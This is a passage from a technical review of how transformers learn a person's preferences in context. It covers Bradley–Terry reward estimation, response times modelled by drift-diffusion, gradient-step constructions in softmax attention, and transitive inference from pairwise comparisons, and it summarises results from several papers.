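However, measuring a strong preference takes many choices. In the one-feature case, estimating θ with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 20 choices if θ = 1 and about 1,600 if θ = 6. Sawarni and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. This error has little effect on the prediction for a query pair that resembles the context pairs, since the person picks the same option more than 99% of the time whether θ is 5 or 7. The effect is larger when two strong preferences conflict, because the outcome then depends on the difference between two large and poorly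 measured numbers.

### Response time as a sign of strength

To get around the curve, Sun and colleagues add the time that people take to choose. They rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about the two options until it is strong enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero, and after time τ it equals

S(τ) = (dᵀθ)τ + B(τ),

where B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The person chooses the second option if S reaches +½ first and the first option if S reaches −½ first. A large reward gap pushes the evidence to a boundary quickly, and nearly always to the one for the preferred option.

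The resulting choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model, so E[z] = tanh(dᵀθ/2). The mean decision time is E[t] = tanh(dᵀθ/2)/(2dᵀθ), or ¼ when the gap is zero. Dividing one by the other cancels the tanh:

dᵀθ = E[z] / (2E[t]).

The ratio is linear in θ, so a single matrix, Σ⁻¹, works for everyone.

| Reward gap | Probability of the preferred option | Mean decision time | Untimed choices worth one timed choice |
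|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.231 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.151 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.083 | 34 |

As the reward gap grows from 3 to 6, the choice probability barely changes, but the mean response time falls by almost half. The last column is calculated from the large-sample variances that Sawarni and colleagues derive with and without response times. When every pair has a reward gap of g, it equals sinh(g)/g. Response times therefore make strong preferences much easier to measure but add little for weak ones.

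The identity holds for averages, but a single response gives only one choice and one time. Under the drift-diffusion model, the average of z/t is larger than E[z]/E[t], because occasional very quick responses make 1/t very large. The excess is 83% for gaps near zero and 33% for a gap of 6, so using single responses would make the relationship nonlinear again. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that each type of person comprises K annotators who share the same θ and answer the same pairs. For each pair, they divide the average of the K choices by the average of the K times. They prove that the mean squared error of the predicted gap approaches zero as K, the length of the training contexts and the length of the new person's context all grow. But few applications could supply such groups of annotators, since the aim was to learn one person's tastes from a few of their own choices.

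When K people with the same tastes answer the same pair, we can estimate how strong their preference is from their labels alone. If 73 out of 100 choose the second option, the reward gap is about log(73/27), or 1.0. Giving the layer these log odds instead of the labels would also make its input approximately linear in θ, without any response times. This method breaks down when all the annotators agree, because the log odds are then infinite. With a gap of 6, a hundred annotators would all agree 78% of the time.

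*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), which introduced the ratio for linear rewards, compares the two approaches in simulations based on three datasets of human choices and response times. The ratio of averages identified a person's best option more reliably than methods that used only choices, including one based on log odds. This fits the view that response times make estimates of preference strength more precise but aren't essential for learning it.

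Averaging over several annotators isn't essential either. Since E[z] = 2(dᵀθ)E[t] on every pair, z − 2t(dᵀθ) averages to zero at the true θ even if each pair appears only once. We can therefore estimate θ by minimising the average of t(dᵀθ)² − z(dᵀθ), which gives θ = ½T⁻¹μ, where T is the average of t·ddᵀ over the person's own pairs. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) develops quadratic losses of this general kind, with coefficients that depend on the choice and the time. One person's choices and times are enough for this estimate, but T differs from person to person, so a layer with a fixed matrix cannot compute it.

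Sawarni and colleagues also avoid repeated annotations. They first fit the rewards with ordinary logistic regression and estimate the expected response time for each pair. They then fit the rewards again with a loss designed so that small errors in the first step barely affect the second. In their tests on artificial rewards and on pairs of AI-generated images, this method had smaller errors than logistic regression, but they simulated the response times with the drift-diffusion model itself.

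Using response times also introduces a new error, because some people want more evidence than others before they decide. Someone whose boundaries are at ±1 instead of ±½ chooses more slowly and more consistently. For this person, E[z]/(2E[t]) is only a quarter of the log odds of their choices, so an option they pick 98% of the time would get a predicted probability of 73%. The estimate still has the right direction but the wrong length, the error that response times were supposed to remove. Sun and colleagues suggest absorbing the boundary into θ, but this changes the unit of time, so it works only if everyone has the same boundary.

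Recorded times also include the time it takes to read the options. The 2024 bandit study treats reading time as a constant for each person, and in its simulations the method performed almost as well when it ignored reading time. Sawarni and colleagues note that for language, reading time may depend on the text. Someone comparing two 600-word answers will take a long time even if they strongly prefer one of them.

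### Tests on unfamiliar people

Sun and colleagues tested the method on artificial people, using a linear attention layer and GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. The reward vectors in the training population came from two Gaussian groups, and those of the unfamiliar people from a third. The response times came from simulations of the drift-diffusion model. The table shows the share of choices that each model predicted correctly:

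| Model | Input | Familiar people | Unfamiliar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Labels | 0.936 | 0.783 |
| Linear attention | Labels and times | 0.878 | 0.891 |
| GPT-2 | Labels | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| GPT-2 | Labels and times | 0.905 | 0.875 |

Adding response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar people by 11 points for linear attention and 18 points for GPT-2, but lowered it on familiar people by 6 and 2 points respectively. The loss makes sense for the linear layer because, with labels alone, the best matrix uses which tastes are common in the training population, and this helps as long as new people resemble that population.

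These results do not test Theorem 2 directly. In the one-feature example that proves the theorem, every predicted choice is correct, so a fall in accuracy must involve estimates with the wrong direction. GPT-2 showed a similar pattern, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the two training groups. Sun and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that the problem lies in the labels and not in the size of the model. Their explanation is less likely, because the labels determine θ and GPT-2 lost more accuracy on unfamiliar people than the linear layer did. Training on many more groups would help to decide between the two explanations.

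The comparison also changes two things at once, because the version with times receives averages over K annotators. The averaged labels would carry information about strength even without the times, so a fairer control would give the model those labels alone.

The second test used real choices and real response times. Each of 42 participants answered between 60 and 200 questions about food. Each option consisted of two foods, and the participant would receive one of them at random. The features were the participant's own earlier ratings of the two foods, along with squares and products of those ratings. Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 on most of the participants and treated a small group of the others as a new type of person:

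| Input | People | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Familiar | 0.606 | 0.679 | 0.675 |
| Labels | Unfamiliar | 0.581 | 0.625 | 0.631 |
| Labels and times | Familiar | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| Labels and times | Unfamiliar | 0.605 | 0.667 | 0.705 |

At 16 examples, response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar people from 0.631 to 0.705, nearly closing the gap with familiar people. This is better evidence than the simulation because real people may not follow the drift-diffusion model. However, accuracy on familiar people also rose by 3.5 points, so about half of the gain is probably unrelated to unfamiliar tastes. The features also include each person's ratings of each food, so the model only had to learn how people combine those ratings, which is a different problem from learning which qualities someone values in a written answer.

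### Strength signals for written answers

So far, response times have not helped with text. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of paired AI answers in which four of 227 crowdworkers judged each pair. The method assumes only that faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. It sorts the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest preference and trains the model to reproduce that order.

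The loss builds the ranking one place at a time. Let s be the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer. The probability that a comparison takes the next place is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all the comparisons not yet ranked. A dummy entry with a score of zero always comes last, which pushes the reward of each chosen answer above that of the rejected answer. For a group with a single comparison, this is the Bradley–Terry loss.

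In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61–83% of the data. On MultiPref, rankings based on response time did poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this was because annotators also had to rate and justify each preference, which lengthened the recorded times. Agreement among the four annotators worked much better, raising the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 points and matching the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Agreement is an average of several labels, so the most useful signal of preference strength in this experiment came from the choices themselves.

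Agreement has its own ambiguity, however. People may split evenly because two answers are equally good, or because one is much better in a way that few of them notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of a choice as

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the reward gap a person would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they pay to it, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the first answer. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, attention only rescales θ and does no harm. If β varies from pair to pair, choices reveal βΔ but not Δ, and no amount of data can separate the two. The argument that μ determines θ no longer applies, because it assumes that a person's choices all follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same θ.

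Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but the difference between B and C is much easier to notice than the other two differences. The log odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. Most choices favor the better answer in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives B a reward of 0.33 and A only 0.27, relative to C.

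Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, but Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from people with different tastes would too.

Response times might help to distinguish a near tie from a difference that people missed. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 participants judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The mean response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. A single response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while a single choice carried 0.0001 bits, so it takes many choices to reveal the size. But if inattention slows the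 build-up of evidence in the drift-diffusion model, it affects both choices and response times, and both would then reveal only the product βΔ.

Even a perfect estimate of θ measures only how consistently someone chooses, which can differ from how much the choice matters to them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice. People choose both improvements almost every time, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them the same reward gap. This is fine for predicting choices but a problem for a developer who has to decide which of the two errors to fix.

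Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked annotators how much they would pay for the better answer, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage is expected, because only the first model was trained on payment amounts. Annotators reported that naming an amount took about 6–10% longer than choosing.

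## What can deeper transformers with softmax attention compute?

A deeper transformer can correct its first estimate of a person's reward vector. The one-layer rule amounts to a single gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss, and for some people its probabilities stay wrong no matter how many of their choices are in the prompt. If each later layer takes another step on the same context pairs, the estimate approaches the reward vector that best fits those pairs. Fitting the vector this way is logistic regression, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also says of reward models, so results about in-context logistic regression apply to preferences too.

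### What the second step adds

Take the earlier case in which the two options always differ by one unit of a single feature. Let p be the share of the person's choices that went to the option with more of that feature. A gradient step of size η changes the estimate from θ to

θ + η(p − σ(θ)).

The first step starts at θ = 0, where σ(θ) is 0.5, so it compares the person's choices with a coin toss. The second step compares them with the predictions of the first estimate. With η = 5.2, the first step is exactly the one-layer rule with U = 2.60. Over a long context, the predicted probabilities are:

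| True θ | True probability | 1 step | 2 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.769 | 0.732 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.913 | 0.928 | 0.951 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.930 | 0.950 | 0.983 |

For the person with θ = 1, the first step overshoots and the second moves back. For the other two people, the first step falls short and the second moves further. No fixed matrix applied to the preference moment can make both corrections. After three steps the prediction for θ = 6 is 0.96, so an assistant that asks for confirmation whenever it is less than 95% sure would stop asking this person.

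With several features, the second step gives more weight to the context pairs that the first estimate predicts badly. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) identifies the same weighting in the gradient used to train a preference model.

Two steps may still be far too few. In the earlier case with worked examples and cited sources, the person picks an extra source over an extra example with probability 0.88, but the one-layer rule predicts 0.30. A second step with the same matrix leaves the prediction at 0.30, and the prediction takes about 40 steps to pass 0.5. Some answers differ by five sources, so the matrix changes the weight on sources only a little at each step. Layers with different matrices could change it faster. Sun and colleagues also cite constructions in which transformers run second-order methods, which adjust each step to the curvature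 of the loss and usually need far fewer steps.

More steps can also make predictions worse when the context is short. If someone picks the same kind of option in all three of their choices, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as θ grows, and the predicted probability approaches 1. But if σ(θ) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in the training population, the ideal prediction is 0.8. A deep model therefore has to stop early or shrink its estimate at each step, which has the same effect as penalizing large θ in the loss.

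### How the layers carry out the steps

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, gave the first general construction with error bounds for several gradient steps on losses such as the logistic one. Every column of the input holds an example and a copy of the current estimate. In each layer:

1. The attention scores combine the estimate with each example's features and label, to measure how far the prediction for that example is from its label.
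2. The values hold the example's features, so the weighted sum is the gradient.
3. The layer adds a multiple of this sum to every copy of the estimate.

The next layer repeats the calculation with the new estimate, and a final layer applies the estimate to the query. In this way, an (L + 1)-layer transformer can approximate L gradient steps on any smooth convex loss. The errors from the steps add up but do not compound, because the loss is convex.

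Instead of applying softmax, the attention in this construction replaces each negative score with zero and divides by the number of examples, so a single head can produce only a function made of two straight pieces. The layer therefore needs many heads to approximate the sigmoid's curve. For logistic regression, the number of heads grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error.

The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. But it is also proportional to the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the loss, which is very large for strong preferences. In the one-feature case, the bound requires 20 layers to guarantee a probability within 0.01 of the full fit when θ = 1, and more than 460,000 when θ = 6. The bound is very pessimistic, since the iteration in the table gets that close in about 15 steps. Still, it shows why we can't infer much about extreme preferences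 from a guarantee for moderate ones.

A single softmax attention head can take an exact gradient step. In Zhang and Cao's construction, each context column holds the product zₗdₗ, and one extra column holds the estimate θ. The score for pair l is −zₗdₗᵀθ, so its softmax weight is proportional to exp(−zₗdₗᵀθ), which is large when the estimate predicts that choice badly. The layer adds a multiple of the weighted average of the zₗdₗ to θ. This update is a gradient step on the exponential loss, the average of exp(−zₗdₗᵀθ), divided by the current value of that loss because softmax normalizes the weights.

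For the four choices used earlier, the softmax weights in the second layer are 0.21, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.17. The corresponding shares in a second Bradley–Terry step are 0.23, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.19, so softmax attention gives slightly more weight to the worst-predicted pair.

Dividing the gradient by the loss matters when a person's choices are perfectly consistent with some reward vector. The gradient then shrinks as the fit improves, so ordinary gradient descent becomes very slow. With the division, the distance between the estimated direction and the direction that separates the choices by the widest margin falls in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. The known rate for ordinary gradient descent is about log log L / log L.

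Zhang and Cao assume noiseless labels, but real choices are noisy. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the context is long, the exponential loss is lowest at exactly θ/2. For a pair with reward gap t, the expected loss is p·exp(−s) + (1 − p)·exp(s), where p = σ(t) and s is the estimated gap, which is lowest at s = t/2. Doubling the final estimate would therefore recover θ. Over a short context, however, the exponential loss is sensitive to mistaken choices. A choice that goes against an estimated gap of 5 gets 148 times the weight of a choice between two options with equal estimated rewards, compared with about twice the weight in a Bradley–Terry step.

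### When extra layers do not help

Stacking linear attention layers may not fix the one-layer rule's errors. If each layer takes a gradient step on the squared loss, as trained linear layers do in regression, more steps lead to the least-squares estimate. Over a long context, that estimate is Σ⁻¹μ, which is again a fixed matrix times the preference moment. The nonlinearity that corrects for the curve in μ has to come from the softmax or the feed-forward layers, which transform each column separately between attention layers.

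*How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) trained transformers to continue a sequence of vectors. Linear attention with more than two layers did worse than gradient descent, but a full transformer with softmax and feed-forward layers did better than the same number of gradient steps. The benefit depends on the task, because adding softmax stopped the model from learning the rule in the simplest version of the problem.

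Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, compared several layers with one layer that can pass on the same total amount of information. They found that depth helps only if the results of one layer's measurements of the task change what the next layer should measure. This never happens in linear regression with Gaussian true weights, because the uncertainty left after a measurement is the same whatever the result, so one wide layer can take all the measurements at once.

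In their contrasting case, the possible weight vectors are the leaves of a tree. Each layer takes one measurement, and the result determines which branch the next layer examines. Trained linear-attention models with feed-forward layers learned this strategy and outperformed a single layer. When Raj and Reddy changed the intermediate results inside the models, the later measurements changed accordingly.

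Human tastes might be organised like this. For example, a model could first work out whether someone is a programmer and then which style of code they like. But Raj and Reddy used numerical labels, which are linear in the true weights apart from noise. With binary choices, depth also helps correct for the curve in μ, even if tastes are Gaussian.

Earlier work by Bordelon and colleagues showed that depth helps linear regression when the covariance of the inputs varies between prompts. The equivalent for preferences is that some people see options that differ mainly in length, while others see options that differ mainly in tone. Repeated steps on each person's own pairs can suit both groups, which one fixed matrix cannot do.

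### Improving an answer from rewarded responses

*A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) constructs softmax layers that take a Bradley–Terry gradient step to improve an answer, not to predict anyone's choice. The context holds several responses to one question, each with a numerical reward, and the model outputs a new response. The construction is meant to explain self-correction, in which a language model drafts an answer, receives a critique and tries again.

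Each response is a vector y, and o is the model's current output. The loss assumes that responses closer to o are better, so the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

β₁ = exp(−‖o − y₁‖²) / [exp(−‖o − y₁‖²) + exp(−‖o − y₂‖²)],

and β₂ = 1 − β₁. If response 1 has the higher reward, a gradient step of size η on −log β₁ changes the output by

2η[y₁ − (β₁y₁ + β₂y₂)].

Two softmax heads compute the two terms:

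1. The scores of one head rise steeply with the reward, so nearly all its attention goes to y₁.
2. The scores of the other head are −‖o − yⱼ‖², so its attention weights are β₁ and β₂ and its output is the average response.

Suppose the responses are single numbers, with y₁ = 1, y₂ = −0.5 and o = 0. The worse response is closer to the output, so β₁ is 0.32 and β₂ is 0.68, and the weighted average of the responses is −0.02. With η = 0.1, the output moves from 0 to 0.20. The layer stores this change by shifting the responses the opposite way, which gives the same distances as moving the output.

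The change also equals 2ηβ₂(y₁ − y₂), so it is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. This probability never reaches zero, so with only two responses, repeated steps would move the output past y₁ and ever further from y₂, even if y₁ were a perfect answer.

Ranking more than two responses takes more layers. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response. For N responses, its gradient has N − 1 terms, one for each choice. A softmax head can easily select the response with the highest reward, but not the third highest. Wang and colleagues therefore use one block of three attention heads and a feed-forward layer for each term. Each block computes the term for the best remaining response, and its feed-forward layer masks that response so the next block selects the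 next best. One gradient step on a ranking of 20 responses takes 19 blocks, and two steps take 38.

Labelled preference pairs don't need this extra depth, because the label already shows which option won. One layer can therefore process all the context pairs at once, and more layers are needed only for further steps. The loss in Wang and colleagues' setup is convex because ‖o‖² cancels from every comparison between two responses, although they suggest that their objective is non-convex and therefore harder than regression.

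### What training finds

All of these constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training might produce different weights. Those could predict equally well by a different method, or predict less well.

Bai and colleagues partly bridge this gap for logistic regression. They prove a bound for the transformer with the lowest loss on n training prompts, each with N examples of d features. Its squared error exceeds that of the true probabilities by at most about √(d⁵N/n) + d/N, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 features and 100 examples, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes about a billion prompts. The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss, and it doesn't show that the resulting model runs gradient descent internally.

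In practice, training needs far less data than such bounds suggest. Bai and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on noise-free linear classification with 20 features and 40 examples, and it matched the best standard method they tried. Another model, trained on a mixture of regression and classification, nearly matched least squares on regression and logistic regression on classification. These experiments measured the models' predictions, and different internal calculations could produce the same predictions.

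The same problem affects the experiments of Wang and colleagues, who trained GPT-2-style models with 20 layers and three heads on artificial responses. Gradient descent did better when there were few responses in the context, and the transformer did slightly better with 14. They then changed one part of the model at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 layers | Much larger errors |
| More than 15 layers | Little further gain |
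| Linear attention | Almost no learning |
| One head | Poor results |
| Four or six heads | About the same as three |
| No feed-forward layers | No learning |

These results fit the construction, which needs softmax, three heads, feed-forward layers and many blocks. However, each artificial response was a mixture of the correct answer and noise, and its reward was the correct answer's share of that mixture. A weighted average that strongly favours high rewards would also do well, without ranking or gradient steps. The tests therefore do not show which method the trained models used.

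Dragutinović and colleagues compared a trained softmax layer with a specific algorithm much more closely. For each prompt, they drew five random points on a sphere, one per class, and hid them from the model. The context held 100 other points, 20 from each class, each labelled with the class of the nearest hidden point, and the model had to classify one more. Most tests used five dimensions and a single attention head.

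The algorithm was one step of kernel gradient descent, which is gradient descent on a model whose class boundaries can be curved. One step from zero scores each class by summing the kernel values, or closeness weights, between the query and that class's examples. Softmax attention computes the same score with a bell-shaped kernel, except that it divides by the sum of the kernel values over all the examples. This division in effect shortens the step when many examples lie near the query.

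Dragutinović and colleagues chose the kernel width and step size that gave the algorithm the lowest loss, then measured its agreement with the trained layer in two ways:

- On 512 prompts, they compared the loss, the probability of the correct class and the entropy, which measures how spread out the prediction is.
- Throughout training, they averaged three quantities over 100 prompts: the difference between the two predictions, the difference between their sensitivities to small movements of the query, and the cosine similarity of those sensitivities.

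By the end of training, the two were almost identical on the first set of measures and very similar on the second. Including the sensitivities makes this better evidence than accuracy alone, because two methods can make the same prediction but respond differently when the query changes.

They also tested the advantages of softmax over linear attention separately. Kernel gradient descent with a well-chosen width and a fixed step size was about as accurate as the trained softmax layer, but its loss was higher because it was less confident on easy prompts. Softmax attention with a badly chosen width gained little from its adaptive step size. The trained layer therefore gets most of its accuracy from learning the width, and its better confidence from the adaptive step size.

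In some training runs, the layer learned to attend to the most distant examples and rule out their classes, rather than copy the labels of nearby ones. For preference pairs, this strategy could let softmax attention use opposite pairs as evidence, which linear attention does with negative weights. A model with two heads could use both strategies.

The study covers only one step, and its labels contain no noise. Describing that step as gradient descent adds little to describing softmax attention as a weighted vote. The gradient descent description would matter more if several layers took successive steps, but Dragutinović and colleagues leave open whether they do.

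Zhang and Cao provide the most direct evidence on what several layers can compute with binary labels. They trained a single softmax layer to copy one step of ordinary gradient descent. They proved that training converges to a layer that takes a step of normalised gradient descent instead, and their experiments confirmed it. Applying this layer repeatedly gave estimates close to those of normalised gradient descent, even when the features came from distributions unlike those in training.

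They then trained looped models, in which every layer has the same weights, from scratch with 5, 10 and 20 layers. Each prompt had 60 examples with 20 features each. Deeper models reached lower error and learned faster, and the weights of the 20-layer model had the pattern the construction predicts. This is good evidence that training can find a multi-step method, although their convergence proof covers only the single layer. The setup also makes the method easier to find. The input contains the product of label and feature, and the layers share their weights. The training loss compares the model's estimate with the true weight vector, whereas a preference model has only the person's recorded choices to learn from.

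No study described here shows that a multi-layer transformer trained on preference pairs runs gradient steps on the Bradley–Terry loss. Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 on such pairs and measured its accuracy, but did not examine its layers. If GPT-2 read options and labels from separate positions, it might need one layer to join them, as Dong and colleagues' linear transformers do. That would leave at most 11 of its 12 layers for gradient steps.

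A direct test would be to train models of different depths on noisy choices, extract an estimate of θ after each layer, and compare it with successive Bradley–Terry steps. A simpler check uses the one-feature case, where the one-layer model's predictions never exceed 0.931. If a deeper model correctly predicts 0.99 for someone with a strong preference, it must be using a different rule.

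## Can a transformer infer a ranking when items have no known features?

A transformer can infer a ranking of items identified only by name, but it can also answer every training question correctly without inferring a ranking. Suppose a person prefers song A to song B and song B to song C, and the prompt contains nothing else about the songs. A model that places the songs on a scale predicts that the person prefers A to C, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. A model that only looks up past comparisons has no basis for a prediction, because the prompt contains no comparison of A and C.

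The similarity-weighted vote of a one-layer transformer helps little when items have no known features. Suppose each song has its own feature, equal to 1 for that song and 0 for the others. Two difference features then overlap only if their pairs share a song. If every prompt has new songs in a new order, the songs are interchangeable in training, so the best attention matrix U acts like a multiple of the identity. The rule then gives each song a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the chain A > B > C > D > E, this difference is +1 for A, −1 for E and 0 for the other three, so the rule predicts a probability of 0.5 that B is preferred to D.

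A second gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss breaks the tie between B and D. After the first step, A has a higher reward than B, so B's loss to A changes B's reward less than its win over C does. If the first step gives A and E rewards of 1 and −1, a second step of the same size gives B 0.46 and D −0.46, and the predicted probability that B beats D is 0.72. Each further step extends the ranking one song further in from each end, so if each layer takes one step, longer chains need more layers.

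### A test from psychology

Psychologists call this kind of reasoning transitive inference. Jean Piaget thought children could not do it until they were about seven. In 1971, Bryant and Trabasso suspected that younger children were forgetting the facts. They drilled children on the four comparisons between neighboring rods in a set of five, from A (the longest) to E (the shortest), then asked whether B or D was longer. Children could answer questions about A or E without inference, because A was always the longer rod and E always the shorter, but B and D were each longer in one comparison and shorter in another. Children as young as four answered correctly. Zentall (2023) recounts in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* that researchers later found the same ability in squirrel monkeys, rats, pigeons and fish.

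A correct answer could come from chaining the facts together (B beats C, C beats D, so B beats D) or from placing all the items on a mental line and comparing their positions. Chaining should produce more errors when the items are further apart, because there are more links to get wrong. With a line, distant items should be easier to tell apart. Animals generally do better on distant pairs, a pattern called the symbolic distance effect, which supports the second method.

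### Orders in the prompt and orders in the weights

Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, gave this test to small transformers with two attention layers. The items were seven images of handwritten characters, A to G, in a random order, so their appearance carried no information about rank. The main experiment had two versions, and in both the model trained only on neighbouring pairs:

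- **Order in the weights.** The order stayed the same throughout training. The prompt held only unrelated pairs with random labels, so the model had to store the order in its weights.
- **Order in the prompt.** Each prompt had new images in a new order. It listed all six neighbouring pairs, each in both orders and with labels, and the query repeated one of them.

They then varied the training of the second kind of model. The table shows how each model did on pairs it had never seen compared, leaving out those with A or G:

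| Training | Accuracy on unseen inner pairs | Better on distant pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Order in the weights, neighbouring queries | Above chance | Yes |
| Order in the prompt, neighbouring queries | Chance | No |
| Order in the prompt, all pairs as queries | Above chance | No |
| Linear regression only | Above chance | Yes |

The model in the second row learned to copy labels. Attention heads in its first layer attended to the previous position, which let the model link each label to its pair. Heads in the second layer then found the context pair that matched the query and copied its label. This ability appeared abruptly, about 12,000 steps into training. When Geerts and colleagues switched off all but two of the second-layer heads, accuracy depended on how strongly the remaining two attended to the matching pair. The model did beat chance on unseen pairs that included A or G, but those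 pairs require learning only that A never loses and G never wins.

Copying and ranking both give a perfect score on neighbouring pairs, so the training loss does not distinguish between them. The experiment therefore shows which solution training tends to find. The third row shows that the same architecture can rank items from the prompt when its training queries require ranking.

The regression result is more surprising because that model never trained on comparisons. It had learned from prompts containing inputs x and outputs Wx, with a new W in each prompt. Geerts and colleagues gave it the comparison prompts without further training, and it ranked the items without forming any copying heads. Their explanation is that a linear fit to labels of +1 and −1 gives each item a score and predicts the difference between two scores, so its predictions are automatically transitive. One gradient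 step would only count wins and losses, so the model probably does more, but the researchers did not identify the calculation.

### Why small weights favour a scale

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) examines a one-layer transformer that stores a ranking in its weights. The model trained only on pairs of neighbouring items, in rankings of 10, 15 or 20 items. Since the prompt contained no examples, the results concern what a model can learn during training, not how it adapts to a new person.

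The model got the training pairs right almost immediately. Accuracy on distant pairs rose later, as the items' embeddings (the vectors that represent them) gathered along a line in rank order. With 15 items, the correlation between an item's position on the line and its rank reached 0.96. The model was also more confident about pairs that were further apart. As training continued, both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs deteriorated. Singh reports the geometry at the point where distant-pair accuracy peaked, which could not be found by tracking only the training pairs.

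The line never formed without weight decay, a part of training that keeps shrinking the weights. Singh's explanation is that a line is the cheapest way to satisfy the comparisons. Suppose the model scores item i by the component sᵢ of its embedding hᵢ along one fixed direction. Weight decay then favours the embeddings that solve

minimise Σ‖hᵢ‖² subject to sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ,

where γ is the margin that training demands between neighbours. Any part of an embedding that points away from the fixed direction adds to the cost without helping to meet the margins, so the best solution has none. The scores end up equally spaced around zero. For five items and γ = 1, they are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The model never trained on the first and last items together, but their scores differ by 4.

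Singh acknowledges that the argument replaces the attention and feed-forward layers with a single fixed direction, and that it describes the best solution but not how training proceeds. It therefore does not explain why the line forms late and then fades. It also does not explain why items at the ends of the trained model's line were further apart than those in the middle. Singh attributes the wider spacing to the end items having only one neighbour, but the minimisation above already accounts for this and still gives equal spacing.

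Weight decay is not always necessary either. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers without it in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*. The networks still generalised from neighbouring pairs to distant ones, with higher accuracy at greater distances. They had first trained on many other orders, which may have helped.

Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, offer a fuller account, for a simpler model that fits a weighted sum of fixed features. Its score for item j against item k is

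- rⱼ − rₖ if the pair is new,
- m·y + (1 − m)(rⱼ − rₖ) if the pair was in the training data.

Here r is an item's learned rank, y is the recorded label (+1 or −1), and m is the weight on memory. The balance depends on a number α between 0 and 1, which measures how far the model represents a pair as a unique combination instead of as two separate items. For a simple network with one hidden layer, α is typically about 0.15. With seven items and no penalty on the weights, their formulas give these scores:

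| Pair | α = 0 | α = 0.15 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any neighbouring pair (seen) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C against E (unseen) | 2 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B against F (unseen) | 4 | 1.24 | 0.20 | 0 |
| A against G (unseen) | 6 | 2.40 | 0.73 | 0 |

All four models fit the training data perfectly. The one with α = 0 has a pure scale, and the one with α = 1 is a lookup table. In the models with α between 0 and 1, the gaps between neighboring items widen toward the ends of the scale, as they did in Singh's transformer. At α = 0.15, the ranks of A and B differ by 0.58 and those of C and D by only 0.26.

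A network that stores comparisons in its weights does not necessarily learn to place the items on a single scale. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, found that networks generalised poorly on transitive inference when they could change their features during training, although being able to do so helps on many other tasks.

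### Telling copying from ranking

A model can therefore predict a person's past choices perfectly without representing how much they value anything. Only pairs that the model has not seen compared can reveal the difference, and they should exclude the best and worst items:

| Method | Seen pairs | Unseen inner pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Correct | Chance |
| Scale | Correct | Correct, most reliably for distant pairs |
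| Chaining | Correct | Correct, least reliably for distant pairs |

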